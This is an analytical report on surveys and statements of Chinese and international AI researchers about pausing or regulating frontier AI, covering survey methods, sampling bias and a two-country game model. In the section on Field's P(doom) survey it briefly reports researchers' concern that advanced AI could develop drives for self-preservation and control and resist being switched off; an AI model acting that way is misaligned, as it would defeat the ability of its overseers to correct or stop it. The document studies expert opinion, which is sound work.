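The international surveys reached few researchers in China. The University College London survey, for example, had only about 300 respondents who worked in China. Two other surveys covered larger groups in the country, but one included many people from outside AI and the other included only students. In both, most respondents wanted binding rules on AI, and about a third supported a six-month pause.

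### The 2023 survey on the pause letter

The Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, a Beijing organisation led by Zeng Yi, surveyed people in China within two weeks of the Future of Life Institute's pause letter. By 4 April 2023, 566 people from most of the country's provinces had filled in its anonymous online questionnaire. Zeng and his three co-authors don't explain how they recruited the respondents, so nobody can calculate a response rate.

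The respondents included developers of large models, other AI researchers, scientists from other fields, humanities scholars and members of the public. They were well informed, since 92% had already heard of "giant AI models", but the overall results can't be read as the views of AI researchers. They answered the question about a pause as follows:

- Pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months: 27.4%
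- Pause all large-model research for six months: 5.65%
- Don't support a pause: 30.6%
- Don't believe a pause would be effective: 29.5%

The remaining 7% or so gave none of these answers. Supporters of some kind of pause outnumbered opponents by 33.0% to 30.6%, but this result depends on how one counts the people who doubted that a pause would work. One complaint in the written comments, that stopping for six months "will not bring about any change", could also come from someone who wanted a much longer halt.

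People in AI and computer science were less favourable to a pause than people in psychology, healthcare and biology, or the humanities and social sciences. More than 24% of large-model developers and other AI researchers supported pausing systems beyond GPT-4, or more than 27% including those who would pause all large-model research, only a few points below the overall figures. The difference in opposition was larger, with 45.7% of people who worked on large models opposing the pause.

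That last figure probably comes from a small group. The percentages published for people who worked on large models fit a group of 70, 32 of whom opposed the pause, although a multiple of 70 would fit too. In a random sample of 70, chance could shift the result by about 12 points in either direction. The write-up also contains mistakes, such as attributing one opinion to 0.15% of participants, which would be less than one person.

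Support for rules was much higher. Zeng's group asked whether an "ethics, safety, and governance framework" should be mandatory for every large AI model used in social services, and 90.81% said yes. Support was 81.4% among people who worked on large models and 93.2% among other AI professionals. Even among respondents who opposed the pause, 82.7% wanted mandatory frameworks.

The question was easy to agree with because it didn't specify what a framework would contain or who would enforce it, and it covered models in use, not the training of new ones. One respondent might have been thinking of privacy rules and another of a licence for every model. The answers show that few respondents objected to binding rules in principle, but not how strict they wanted the rules to be.

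Supporters of a pause mentioned opaque models, loss of control, misuse, unemployment and threats to human existence. Some thought AI was developing too fast for anyone to regulate it effectively. Many opponents thought the benefits outweighed the drawbacks, or that China should develop AI and govern it at the same time. Others thought large models were overrated and would never gain abilities beyond human imagination. Progress since 2023 has weakened that last reason, so some of these opponents may have changed their minds.

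About 86% of respondents also thought that continued work on large models would benefit society. If 33% supported some kind of pause, at least 19% must have held both views. Optimism about AI therefore does not reliably indicate whether someone in China supports a pause.

The unexplained recruitment could have skewed the results in either direction. Zeng had signed the pause letter, as MIRI notes, so people who followed his work may have been more sympathetic to it than most. But developers who felt threatened by the letter also had a reason to respond.

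### Students at Tsinghua and Peking University

A year later, Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, published the views of 1,028 students at China's two most prestigious universities, about half from each. They recruited the students on 18–20 April 2024 through online forums open only to current students, and paid each 3 to 20 yuan. Both universities have prominent AI programmes, and some of the students may since have become AI researchers. But the results aren't broken down by subject, so they don't show whether computer science students differed from the rest.

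Thirty-five percent of the students agreed with a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large-scale AI systems, 43% disagreed, and 21% were neutral or uncertain. Most (85%) thought the Chinese government should regulate AI, while 6% disagreed.

Opposition to a pause was higher than the 31% in the 2023 survey, but this doesn't show that opinion had hardened. Zeng's group let respondents say that a pause wouldn't work, and almost 30% did. Corvino and Li didn't offer that option, so students with the same doubt may have chosen "disagree" or "neutral".

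Only 17% of the students agreed that AI could eventually threaten the human race, and 64% disagreed. Since twice as many students supported a pause as agreed that this threat existed, at least half of the pause's supporters must have had another reason. One may have been surveillance and loss of privacy, which more students ranked as their greatest concern than any other risk.

Corvino and Li break down their results only by gender and university. Men were more likely than women to expect AI to do more good than harm (83% compared with 76%). Tsinghua students, who said they knew more about AI, were less inclined than Peking University students to believe it would surpass human intelligence.

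For comparison, Corvino and Li cite polls of the American public from 2022 and 2023. In a YouGov poll, 58–61% of respondents supported a pause on some kinds of AI development, depending on the wording, and Rethink Priorities estimated that 51% of American adults would support one. There is almost no contrast on regulation, since 55–82% of Americans favoured government regulation, depending on the question. The American polls covered adults of all ages and did not measure the views of American researchers. In 2023, when the pollsters asked about a pause, the letter was also fresher in people's minds than in April 2024.

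The two Chinese surveys largely agree on the main point, but the gap between 85–91% support for rules and about one-third support for a pause should be interpreted cautiously. A pause has an obvious downside, while "regulation" could mean many things. China had also been regulating AI since 2021, so students who supported regulation may just have been content with existing policy. Corvino and Li add that students may have been reluctant to contradict the government's position, even anonymously.

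Researchers' views on a pause may also have depended on when they expected advanced AI to arrive. Someone who thinks dangerous systems are decades away can support regulation now without seeing a need to stop development. In 2023, Zeng's centre ran another survey, of young and middle-aged scholars and students in AI-related fields. According to Corvino and Li, 76% thought "strong AI" was achievable, a term that covered everything from human-level AI to superintelligence, but most didn't expect it before 2050.

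### Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo

*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a review on the blog Logogram, describes the views of three leading Chinese scientists, Huang, Zhou and Zhang, and why they want rules for AI. It draws mostly on speeches and articles in Chinese. All three take the danger of losing control of AI seriously. Huang once supported a pause, but he and Zhou have recently put more emphasis on building defences and developing AI safely. Zhang has argued for laws and close supervision.

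The reviewer chose these scientists partly because they are among the most vocal in China on safety, so they probably worry more about it than their colleagues. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) describes the Chinese scholars who have expressed concern about existential risk as an "influential minority". Scientists in China also have to keep within political limits when they speak publicly. But the reviewer points out that most of these remarks were for Chinese audiences and nobody promoted them abroad, so the scientists are unlikely to have made them just to impress foreigners.

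Huang Tiejun is a professor at Peking University and chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit research organisation that was among the first in China to build large language models. In 2015 he wrote that nothing fundamental prevented machines from surpassing the human brain. He hoped such a "superbrain" would be less narrow-minded than people, but admitted it might be a devil rather than an angel.

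In 2021 Huang and six co-authors published an early Chinese paper on the dangers of AGI. They identified three sources of risk: models that people can't interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and the system's possibly uncontrollable "consciousness". The reviewer finds the paper confused in places. For example, it presents evolutionary algorithms, which improve a program through repeated variation and selection, as a feasible way to give AGI human values, but then says that doing so would be extremely difficult.

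Huang signed the pause letter in 2023. In mid-2025 he said the letter was the reason OpenAI still hadn't released GPT-5. The reviewer considers this implausible because OpenAI had launched several other major models in the meantime. In the same interview Huang argued for developing defences faster instead of slowing AI's capabilities, which he compared to building a stronger shield instead of blunting a spear that is too sharp.

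Someone could hold both views by treating a pause as time to build the shield. But without a pause, Huang's approach depends on extensive safety research. He has called for investing as much in dealing with risks as in development, but doubted that this was realistic. His own academy hasn't been a major producer of safety research.

In his most recent comments, he sounds less alarmed than his signature might suggest. In June 2026 he told reporters that self-evolving AI was "feasible but uncontrollable", according to 智东西's *70分钟深度对话黄铁军* (2026), "A 70-minute in-depth conversation with Huang Tiejun". But he didn't want to exaggerate the danger, and thought people and AI might coexist rationally because AI needs electricity and people need food. This is a weak reason for confidence, because people need electricity too, and farms and data centres can compete for land and water.

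Ren (2026) reported in *智源黄铁军* that Huang, at the same conference, compared humans and AI to parents and children. Parents can shape their children's values, but they don't expect to control them for life. If Huang meant the comparison to go that far, he is prepared to accept AI that humans no longer control, which supporters of a ban on superintelligence want to prevent.

Zhou Bowen directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institution that does some of China's best work on testing AI for dangerous abilities. In *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), he and his co-authors argued that safety should improve as fast as capability. The title refers to the 45-degree line that progress would follow on a graph of safety against capability.

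They sorted safety methods into three layers. Methods in the first layer make a model behave roughly as people want, for example by training it on good answers. Methods in the second let developers intervene in the model and correct it more precisely. In the third, the model examines its own actions and improves its understanding of human values. The reviewer objects that some methods seem to be in the wrong layer. Others, such as reliably interpreting what happens inside a model, are still research goals rather than tools developers can use.

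Zhou's law, like Ma Xingjun's wish for safety to advance along with capability, could justify a slowdown whenever safety work falls behind. But capability and safety have no common unit, so someone first has to decide what counts as equal progress. Zhou's laboratory has since worked on this measurement problem. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) assessed frontier AI in seven areas of risk and sorted the results into green, yellow and red zones.

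In July 2026 Zhou used a new comparison in place of the graph. Fan and Jiang (2026), in *上海人工智能实验室主任周伯文*, quote him as saying that people used to see development and safety as a tug-of-war, but that he now preferred to think of a mountain climb. Climbers must make sure of their footing at every step, and can neither ignore danger to reach the top nor stand still for the sake of safety. Zhou thus seems to reject an open-ended halt, though his comparison leaves room for stopping at a specific danger until there is a safe way forward.

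Zhou distinguished AI's risks as a tool, such as cyberattacks, from its risks as a thinking entity, which he compared to a cute tiger cub that might attack people once it has grown. He also mentioned Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that radiologists would soon be out of work, which Hinton has since admitted was wrong. Zhou thought Hinton had overestimated the speed of technical progress and underestimated how closely technology is tied to social institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about slow adoption. Zhou saw one reason to govern AI in how even leading experts misjudge such things.

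Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, has made the most direct case for compulsory rules. He helped set up Tsinghua University's AI group in 1978. He is also chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security technology, so he has a commercial reason to stress the risks.

At a conference in Wuzhen in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Zhang said that scientists had expected to lose control of machines only once the machines were about as intelligent as people. But he argued that people had already lost control of even rudimentary neural networks. He meant that such systems are unreliable and hard to explain, not that they were escaping.

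Zhang wanted mandatory governance through law and public scrutiny to prevent deliberate misuse of AI. To prevent accidents, he recommended rigorous evaluations, remedies prepared in advance, and supervision of research, development and use. Most respondents to the 2023 survey endorsed frameworks for models in use, which did not commit them to supervising research.

He recognises a difficulty in his position. He has said that machines can't become intelligent while completely obeying human control, because they need some freedom and initiative. But he also thinks that people will lose control of machines that surpass them, and that such machines should face restrictions. Together, these views imply that regulators would at some point have to limit intelligence itself.

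Most of Zhang's dated remarks on risk are from 2022 and 2023. He then dismissed the danger that people would use AI to create weapons, but the scientists who met in London in 2026 clearly disagreed. He was still taking part in public discussions in January 2026, when he joined researchers from Chinese companies at the AGI-Next summit in Beijing, according to Stellar Moments' *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation* (2026).

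### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have published an opinion survey of AI researchers or company staff in China in 2025 or 2026, in English or Chinese. The 2025 interviews on automating AI research included only one person described as a professor from China. News reports therefore tend to rely on a few prominent speakers. For example, the headline of International Business Times' *OpenAI And Anthropic Want To Slow AI* (2026) attributed the phrase "development is paramount" to "Chinese experts", but it came from Gao Wen. By contrast, Zeng Yi said in the February interview that China Daily published that slowing down was better than risking disaster.

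*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites research by the consultancy Concordia AI, which found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations. This is a count of what companies publish, not a survey of researchers. The developers' staff might still want stricter rules, since researchers don't usually decide what their employer publishes.

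*Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* describes informal conversations with people who build models at Chinese companies. One researcher, who trained AI agents, said that colleagues took some of their cues on safety from Western institutions such as METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The remark suggests that at least some staff follow the foreign debate, but it doesn't show which side they take.

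Differences in how people define AGI could complicate any future survey. Asia Society found that Chinese labs define AGI as AI that is "smart enough to do human work", not as a conscious or godlike system. People who define AGI this way may see little reason to pause work on it but still want to restrict the kind of superintelligence that Zeng describes. A question about "advanced AI" would not separate their views on the two.

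Researchers at a forum in Beijing on 25 July 2026 discussed safety days after news of the Hugging Face break-in. Zhao, Liu and Kong (2026) reported in *人工智能安全风险凸显* that several researchers considered absolute safety hard to achieve and wanted to reduce risk as far as possible. Chen Xiaoping, who heads a robotics laboratory at the University of Science and Technology of China, called for generative AI to meet specific requirements in each field, with human checks where necessary. Zeng said that his team had catalogued 176 kinds of harmful human behaviour, that current models showed fewer than 30 of them, and that many risks might therefore not have appeared yet.

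These researchers could all support strict rules. But anyone who believes absolute safety is hard to achieve has reason to doubt that a ban on superintelligence could ever end unless scientists accepted some risk.

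## Whether the measured differences between countries are real

The surveys done in China can't show whether researchers there think differently from researchers elsewhere, because nobody asked both groups the same questions. A fair comparison needs researchers in several countries to answer the same questionnaire at about the same time.

Three international surveys meet that condition: Zhang and colleagues' from 2019, Grace and colleagues' from 2023, and O'Donovan and colleagues' from University College London (UCL) in 2024. The one difference they establish well is that researchers who took their first degree in Asia expect human-level AI sooner than the rest. None of their published results compares American and Chinese researchers' views on a slowdown or a pause, so the surveys provide no direct evidence that either country's researchers want more restraint or that the two groups agree.

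### Priorities and trust in 2019

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 conference authors before the release of ChatGPT and the 2023 pause letter, so their results are now mainly of historical interest. They asked how important it was to manage various problems connected with AI. On a scale up to 3, respondents with a first degree from China rated competition between the United States and China 2.26 on average, while those with a European first degree rated it 1.59, a gap of more than a fifth of the scale.

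Many of the respondents with Chinese degrees lived in the United States and had personal reasons to care about its relations with China. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) reports that from 2018 onwards, Chinese researchers there faced long delays in renewing visas, proposals to ban Chinese students altogether, and suspicion of espionage. Someone whose career depended on relations between the two governments might want them to manage their rivalry better, whatever that person thought about the speed of AI development. The phrase about managing competition is also ambiguous, since a government can manage competition by cooperating or by trying to win.

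Across the whole sample, trust was high in international and scientific organisations, moderate in most Western technology companies, and low in national militaries and Chinese technology companies. Respondents who took their first degree in China reported greater trust in companies. This may be a real difference in attitude, or they may tend to pick higher points on any rating scale, as some groups do. That habit alone would raise their ratings of both trust in companies and the importance of competition. Asking people to choose between slower and faster progress mostly avoids this problem.

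### Forecasts by region of first degree

Grace and colleagues grouped their 2023 respondents by the region where they had studied as undergraduates. Those who had studied in Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task 11 years sooner than everyone else did. The comparison included 624 people who had studied in Asia, 499 in Europe, 414 in North America and 72 in other regions. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also found that the Asian group expected this significantly sooner than the North American group, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

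The gap is large, but forecasts of this kind change easily. The whole sample's forecast moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. In 2023, respondents asked to name a year for a given probability put the 50% point 17 years away, while those asked for a probability for a given year put it 34 years away. The investigators assigned the two formats at random, so the format can't have caused the regional gap, but its effect shows that many respondents aren't firmly committed to their dates.

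The remaining regional results concern how good or bad such machines would be for humanity. Respondents divided 100% among five outcomes, and answered the extinction question separately. These are the median answers:

| Outcome | First degree in Asia | North America | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 15% | 10% | 10% |
| On balance good | 30% | 25% | 25% |
| Neutral | 20% | 20% | 20% |
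| On balance bad | 10% | 15% | 17.5% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Extinction or similar (separate question) | 10% | 5% | 5% (Europe only) |

People from Asia were somewhat more hopeful about the ordinary outcomes. Similarly, *What does the public think about AI* reports that the public in China and India is often more optimistic about AI than the public in Western countries.

The Asian group gave extinction twice the probability that the Western group did, but the underlying difference in opinion may be small. Most people answer such questions with round numbers, so a group's median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few members change their answers. The two versions of the extinction question had medians of 5% and 10%, even though nearly the same share of respondents gave at least 10% (47% and 51%). The shares of the Asian and Western groups who gave extinction at least a 10% chance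 might therefore differ by only a few percentage points. The Asian group also gave "extremely bad" outcomes the same 5% as everyone else, although that answer used human extinction as its example.

Grace and colleagues didn't break down answers about the preferred speed of progress by region. Nobody can infer that breakdown from the forecasts alone, but they have published anonymised data, so somebody else may be able to calculate it. It would still compare continents rather than countries, and "Asia" combines people who studied in China with people who studied in India, Japan or Iran.

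### What the UCL sample could detect

O'Donovan and colleagues grouped respondents by the country they worked in, and respondents named 92 countries. Of the respondents, 29% were in the European Union, 25% in the United States, 11% in the United Kingdom and 8% in China. Those in low- and middle-income countries, including China, made up 17% of the sample, and six in ten of them were in China or India.

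The only national comparison in their paper is between researchers in the United Kingdom and the rest, which the team made to see whether it could fairly compare its results with polls of the British public. The UK researchers didn't differ substantially on any major issue, but with roughly 410 UK respondents, the check could easily have missed differences of up to about five percentage points. The first full account of the survey, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), includes no comparison between countries among its thirteen headline findings.

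The sample is nevertheless large enough to compare China with the United States, provided that the difference is fairly big. Suppose that about half the researchers in each country agree with some statement. Two random samples would still give slightly different percentages by luck. With 300 respondents in China and 940 in the United States, the largest gap that luck would commonly produce is

1.96 × √(0.25/300 + 0.25/940) ≈ 0.065, or 6.5 percentage points.

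If 52% of researchers in China and 47% in the United States agreed with a statement, the gap would be too small to show whether the countries really differed. For the UCL survey's statement that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, which four in ten respondents rejected and 29% accepted according to Tech Brew, the two countries' results would have to differ by about 6 points. Luck alone would produce a larger gap about one time in twenty. A comparison of India and the United States would need a gap of about 10 points, because only around 100 respondents worked in India.

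The totals for China and the United States are slightly uncertain because the percentages behind them may be shares of all 4,260 respondents, rather than of the 3,765 who named a country. The 17% given for low- and middle-income countries matches the larger total, since the 714 people there would be 19% of the smaller one. If the national percentages also use the larger total, China had about 340 respondents and the United States 1,065, and the threshold falls to 6.1 points.

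Searching the data for differences between countries would also turn up false ones. Across twenty questions, about one gap would pass a 5% significance threshold by chance even if the countries did not differ. Announcing in advance which question mattered would be safer.

### Who replies

A larger sample reduces random error but not non-response bias. Suppose that 26.4% of 10,000 researchers support a slowdown, and that 15% of supporters answer a survey, compared with 10% of the others. The survey would receive 396 replies from the 2,640 supporters and 736 from the other 7,360 researchers. Supporters would make up 35% of the replies but only 26% of the researchers. If the response rates were reversed, 35% support among the replies would mean 45% support among all the researchers.

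This bias distorts the comparison between countries only if it works differently in each. If worried researchers are equally eager to reply in China and the United States, both percentages will be too high, but the gap between them will be roughly right. The comparison would be misleading if worried researchers were more likely than their colleagues to reply in the United States but less likely to in China. A survey could then find that 35% were worried in both countries when the true figures were 26% in the United States and 45% in China.

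Groups of researchers do differ this much in their willingness to answer a survey. Grace and colleagues used public information about people's careers to compare random samples of 369 who had answered and 589 who hadn't. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among those who answered as among those who hadn't. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average invitee, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

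The low response from Asia matters little for the overall results. If 40% of the people invited were in Asia, they would make up about 34% of the replies, and even a 10-point difference of opinion between Asia and the rest would shift the total by less than one point. It matters more whether the people in Asia who replied resembled those who didn't, which public career records can't show. Differences in payment may also have affected response rates. A trial had shown that paying people raised the response rate substantially, but in some countries the team's payment service allowed only donations to charity.

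### Where researchers studied and where they work

Migration makes every comparison by origin harder to interpret. In Sheehan and Zhuang's sample of 675 authors from the 2019 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, 56% of those with a first degree from China were studying or working at American institutions and 37% at Chinese ones. Of 100 such researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, and ten had moved to Chinese ones.

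A calculation with invented opinions shows how much this can hide. Suppose views depend entirely on where people work, and 50% of researchers in China want a slowdown, compared with 35% in the United States. A survey that grouped these authors by first degree would find about 41% support among those with Chinese degrees, since most of them work in America. Support among those with American degrees would be 35% if nearly all of them also work there. The real gap of 15 points would shrink to six, which is too small for the UCL sample to distinguish from chance.

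Grouping by country of work has the opposite weakness. If upbringing shapes opinions more than surroundings do, the American sample will look more like the Chinese one than it should, because 27% of the authors at American institutions had Chinese first degrees. "Country of work" can also mean either where a researcher works or where their institution has its headquarters. Sheehan and Zhuang selected their 100 researchers by headquarters, so a scientist at an American company's laboratory in Beijing would count as being at an American institution, even though Chinese rules would apply to their work.

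The groups have also changed since 2019. Chinese institutions' share of NeurIPS authors rose from 11% to 28% by 2022, and more researchers of Chinese origin chose to stay in China. A group of researchers with Chinese first degrees would now probably include more people living under Chinese policy than Zhang and colleagues' group did.

Migration is also selective. *The Immigration Preferences of Top AI Researchers*, a survey of conference authors, found that nearly 60% of those outside the United States thought there was more than a 25% chance they would move there within three years. Only 10% said the same of China, which appealed mostly to people who had grown up there or nearby. If cautious researchers were more or less likely than their colleagues to leave China, neither the emigrants nor those who stayed would represent the views of their whole generation.

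### Language, caution and employers

O'Donovan and colleagues offered their questionnaire only in English. Few of the people they invited can have been unable to read it, since all had written or co-written a paper in English. But the team invited every author of a paper, including people whose co-authors may have done most of the writing, and anyone who found a long English questionnaire tiresome could ignore it. The researchers in China who replied were therefore probably more international than their colleagues, and may have followed the Western debate about AI risk more closely.

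A Chinese version of a survey would reach more people but make translation a problem. The usual word for "safety", 安全 (*ānquán*), also means "security", so a researcher who asks for more work on AI 安全 might be thinking of data theft, censorship or loss of control over a powerful model. "Pause" is easier to translate because 暂停 (*zàntíng*) also means a temporary stop. Translators can reduce such problems by having a second person translate the Chinese back into English without seeing the original. Describing a specific action, such as not training any model above a certain size for six months, works even better because it leaves less to interpret.

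People may also hide what they think. If researchers in China are reluctant to contradict the government, as the surveyed students may have been, they would tend to overstate their support for rules and understate their support for a pause, because the government both regulates AI and promotes it. In America, researchers at companies may worry about how their employers will react, and those who are Chinese citizens may worry about their visas. In a 2021 survey that Sheehan and Zhuang cite, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them.

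Survey researchers can ask a sensitive question without learning anyone's answer. They give half the respondents four harmless statements, give the other half the same four plus the sensitive one, and ask everyone only how many they agree with. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.4, about 30% agree with the sensitive statement. The estimate is imprecise even with 1,000 people in each half, with a margin of error of about nine percentage points if people's counts typically differ from the average by about one.

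Even if everyone answers honestly, a survey can show a false difference between countries when its national samples contain different shares of academics and company researchers. In the UCL survey, company researchers were more likely than academics to think that the public worries too much about AI's risks. If 45% of academics and 25% of company researchers in both countries wanted a slowdown, a Chinese sample with 80% academics would show 41% support, and an American sample with 50% academics would show 35%.

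The mix of industry and academic researchers may have affected the regional results from 2023. Industry researchers gave a median probability of 12.75% to extremely good outcomes and 30% to good ones, compared with 10% and 25% for academics. The gap between people with Asian and North American first degrees is similar, so jobs could explain some of it if more of the Asian group worked in companies.

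### A survey that could settle the matter

Polls of the general public offer a partial model for comparing countries. In October 2023 the UK government published a poll of about 1,100 adults in each of nine countries, not including China. Interviewers questioned everyone within five days, and the pollsters weighted the answers to match each country's population. With samples of this size, a gap of just over four percentage points between two countries would be unlikely to arise by chance.

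A survey of AI researchers in China and the United States should be somewhat larger. It would need about 1,570 respondents in each country to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of five percentage points. At the 15% response rate that Grace and colleagues achieved with payment, it would require about 10,500 invitations per country. The investigators would have to recruit company researchers separately in each country, because lists of paper authors miss many of them, and then compare academics with academics and company staff with company staff.

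A joint Chinese and American team should run the survey, so that respondents could send their answers to an institution in their own country. Respondents would choose between Chinese and English and report their citizenship, where they took their first degree, where they work now and for whom. Payment should be worth the same in both countries. Afterwards the team would randomly pick a few hundred people who hadn't replied, offer them more money to answer one question, and use the results to estimate the non-response bias in each country.

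That one question should describe a definite policy, such as a six-month halt to training models more powerful than any now in use. A random third of respondents would see the question with no conditions. Another third would be told that their own country would stop alone, and the rest would be told that China and the United States would both stop under inspection. If the two countries' researchers differed only when their own side stopped alone, the disagreement would be about what rivals would do. If they still differed when both sides stopped, that would suggest another cause, such as different views of the danger or of the drawbacks of a halt.

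## Beliefs that divide researchers: the size of the danger and what rivals would do

Researchers may disagree about a slowdown because they expect different things of AI, or because they disagree about whether rivals would slow down too. Interviews and a small survey support the first explanation. The second has been tested much less, but a simple calculation shows how it could divide researchers who agree completely about the danger.

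### Automated research and explosive growth

Field and colleagues' 25 interviews from 2025 show how disagreement about the size of the danger arises. Most participants considered automated AI research a grave risk, mainly because it could worsen other dangers. In 18 transcripts, participants said it would amplify every other risk from AI, and in 17 they feared that AI would change faster than people could understand or control it.

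Participants disagreed more about whether automation would lead to explosive growth. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself, but 16 transcripts contained technical doubts about such growth. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path from coding tools to automated research through small improvements, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Participant 17, a PhD student, doubted that language models could produce ideas that change the direction of a field, partly because nobody can tell in advance which ideas will do so.

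Each side had an explanation for the other's view. Participant 10, who used to work at a frontier company, said that insiders had seen argument after argument against rapid progress turn out to be false. Participant 18 said that academics who raise the subject risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Sceptics replied that companies have reason to exaggerate because they want to impress investors. People who already believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join these companies, so the two sides may have disagreed before anyone saw the evidence inside the companies.

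Some of the disagreement should shrink as evidence arrives. When participants named signs that would change their minds, the most common was AI getting better at coding, and Claude has since taken over most of the coding at Anthropic. Leicht and Singer (2026) reported in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that researchers increasingly find that their models help them build better ones faster. Academics who were doubtful in 2025 may therefore be less doubtful now.

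How quickly researchers expect AI to advance affects what they want from governments. Those who expect gradual change, as Participant 6 at a frontier company did, can accept regulators responding to problems as they appear, but those who expect a sudden explosion in AI's abilities have reason to want limits in place beforehand.

### Red lines and transparency

Participants disagreed about red lines. Participant 8, formerly of a frontier company, called them "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A fixed limit is crude, but everyone can see it and a company can't easily argue its way around it. A supporter could add that if AI outpaces institutions, governments will need to have agreed on their response in advance.

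The objections were mostly practical. Besides the problems of definition and verification that Participants 24 and 5 raised, some thought enforcement would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. Participant 10 worried that a limit might be set too early, holding back useful work, or too late to be of any use. Participant 11 thought fixed limits were too rigid for such a fast-changing technology.

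Transparency was more popular. Participants suggested requiring companies to report how far they had automated their research, and giving outsiders more information about the models that companies use internally. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models that automate research to themselves, and only a fifth expected a public release. Without reporting rules, outsiders might not know that a company had crossed a red line.

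According to the study's abstract, almost all participants favoured transparency, but in the text only five clearly preferred it to fixed thresholds. Both can be true, because a person can want transparency and thresholds together. The counts are also approximate. Field alone coded the transcripts by theme, and Claude sorted participants' positions for the charts.

### Impressions of China and Europe

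Participants who knew Chinese research communities described widespread scepticism about an intelligence explosion. The main source was Participant 12, a professor whom an appendix lists at a university in China. The professor had raised the subject on Weibo, a Chinese social network, and reported that "people don't think it's possible" or think it is years away. The professor also called Chinese AI companies "very application oriented" and said they just wanted to make money from AI. Several participants described similar doubts in Europe, particularly in Germany and the United Kingdom.

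Field and colleagues warn that their limited data makes these comparisons speculative. Weibo users aren't a sample of AI researchers, and the professor didn't share the users' view. Participant 12 expected people to become the bottleneck in AI research and companies to try to remove them "by all means". The impression may also be out of date, because by 2026 Huang Tiejun was calling self-evolving AI feasible and the panellists in Hong Kong agreed that the industry was already dealing with it.

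Researchers can doubt that there will be an explosion and still expect fast progress. In the 2023 international survey, researchers who had studied in Asia expected human-level AI sooner than others did. If many researchers in China do doubt an explosion, they may oppose a slowdown for the same reason as a sceptical professor in Germany, rather than because of rivalry with the United States.

### AI as a tool or an agent

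In an earlier survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind disagreements about risk. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the NeurIPS conference, and about 10% replied. The 111 respondents had graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. Two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers, most of whom had taken part in the same fellowship.

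Field asked when people should build AGI, defined for this survey as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists:

- As fast as possible: 23%
- Soon, but not as fast as possible: 28%
- Eventually, but not soon: 42%
- Never: 7%

Respondents' other answers tended to form two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool. They thought future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn them off, and that the catastrophic risks were overstated. Others saw advanced AI as an agent that would develop drives for self-preservation and control. People with the first view generally wanted AGI sooner.

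On a five-point scale of agreement, respondents who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4 for the statement "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Those who never wanted AGI averaged 1.8, though there were very few of them.

By contrast, the belief that AGI is too far away to worry about had almost no correlation with when respondents wanted AGI (0.09, where 1 is a perfect match). A sample this small can miss a weak relationship, but respondents seem to have cared more about whether people could control AGI than about how far away it was.

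Field suspects that many sceptics don't know the safety literature. About 63% of respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", methods for supervising AI that is more capable than people, 15% thought that people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

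This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The strongest correlation between familiarity with a safety concept and a belief about AI was −0.30, so each accounts for only about 9% of the variation in the other. Worry about AI may also lead people to read about safety, rather than the reverse. Field randomly assigned respondents one of four short texts, three of them warnings about advanced technology, and their opinions barely changed, though a few minutes' reading is a weak test of whether knowledge changes opinions.

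The two camps also overlap. In the sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

Field didn't ask about a pause or other countries, but one respondent complained in writing that enemy nations were overtaking the United States while it restricted AI, as Europe had. A person can make that objection whether they think of AI as a tool or an agent.

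### A two-country example

Suppose a researcher is deciding whether their country should pause frontier AI, and considers only one rival country. The researcher scores how good each outcome would be for their own country. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

| Outcome | Score for the researcher's country |
|---|---|
| Both countries pause | 4 |
| Their country continues alone | 3 |
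| Both countries continue | 2 |
| Their country pauses alone | 0 |

Let *p* be the chance that the rival pauses. The average score from pausing is 4*p*, because the country gets 4 if the rival pauses and nothing if it doesn't. The average score from continuing is 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Pausing is better only if 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, so *p* must exceed two thirds.

Two researchers can accept every number in the table and still disagree about pausing. Suppose one thinks the rival has an 80% chance of pausing, so pausing scores 3.2 and continuing scores 2.8. The other thinks the chance is 50%, so pausing scores 2 and continuing scores 2.5. If a pollster asks whether their country should pause, the first says yes and the second says no, although they agree about how dangerous AI is and how much a lead is worth.

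The result changes if continuing alone is worth 5 instead of 3. Continuing then scores 2 + 3*p*, which is higher than 4*p* for every possible *p*. Even a researcher certain that the rival will pause would want to continue, because 5 is more than 4. Both countries would still be better off if both paused than if both continued, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

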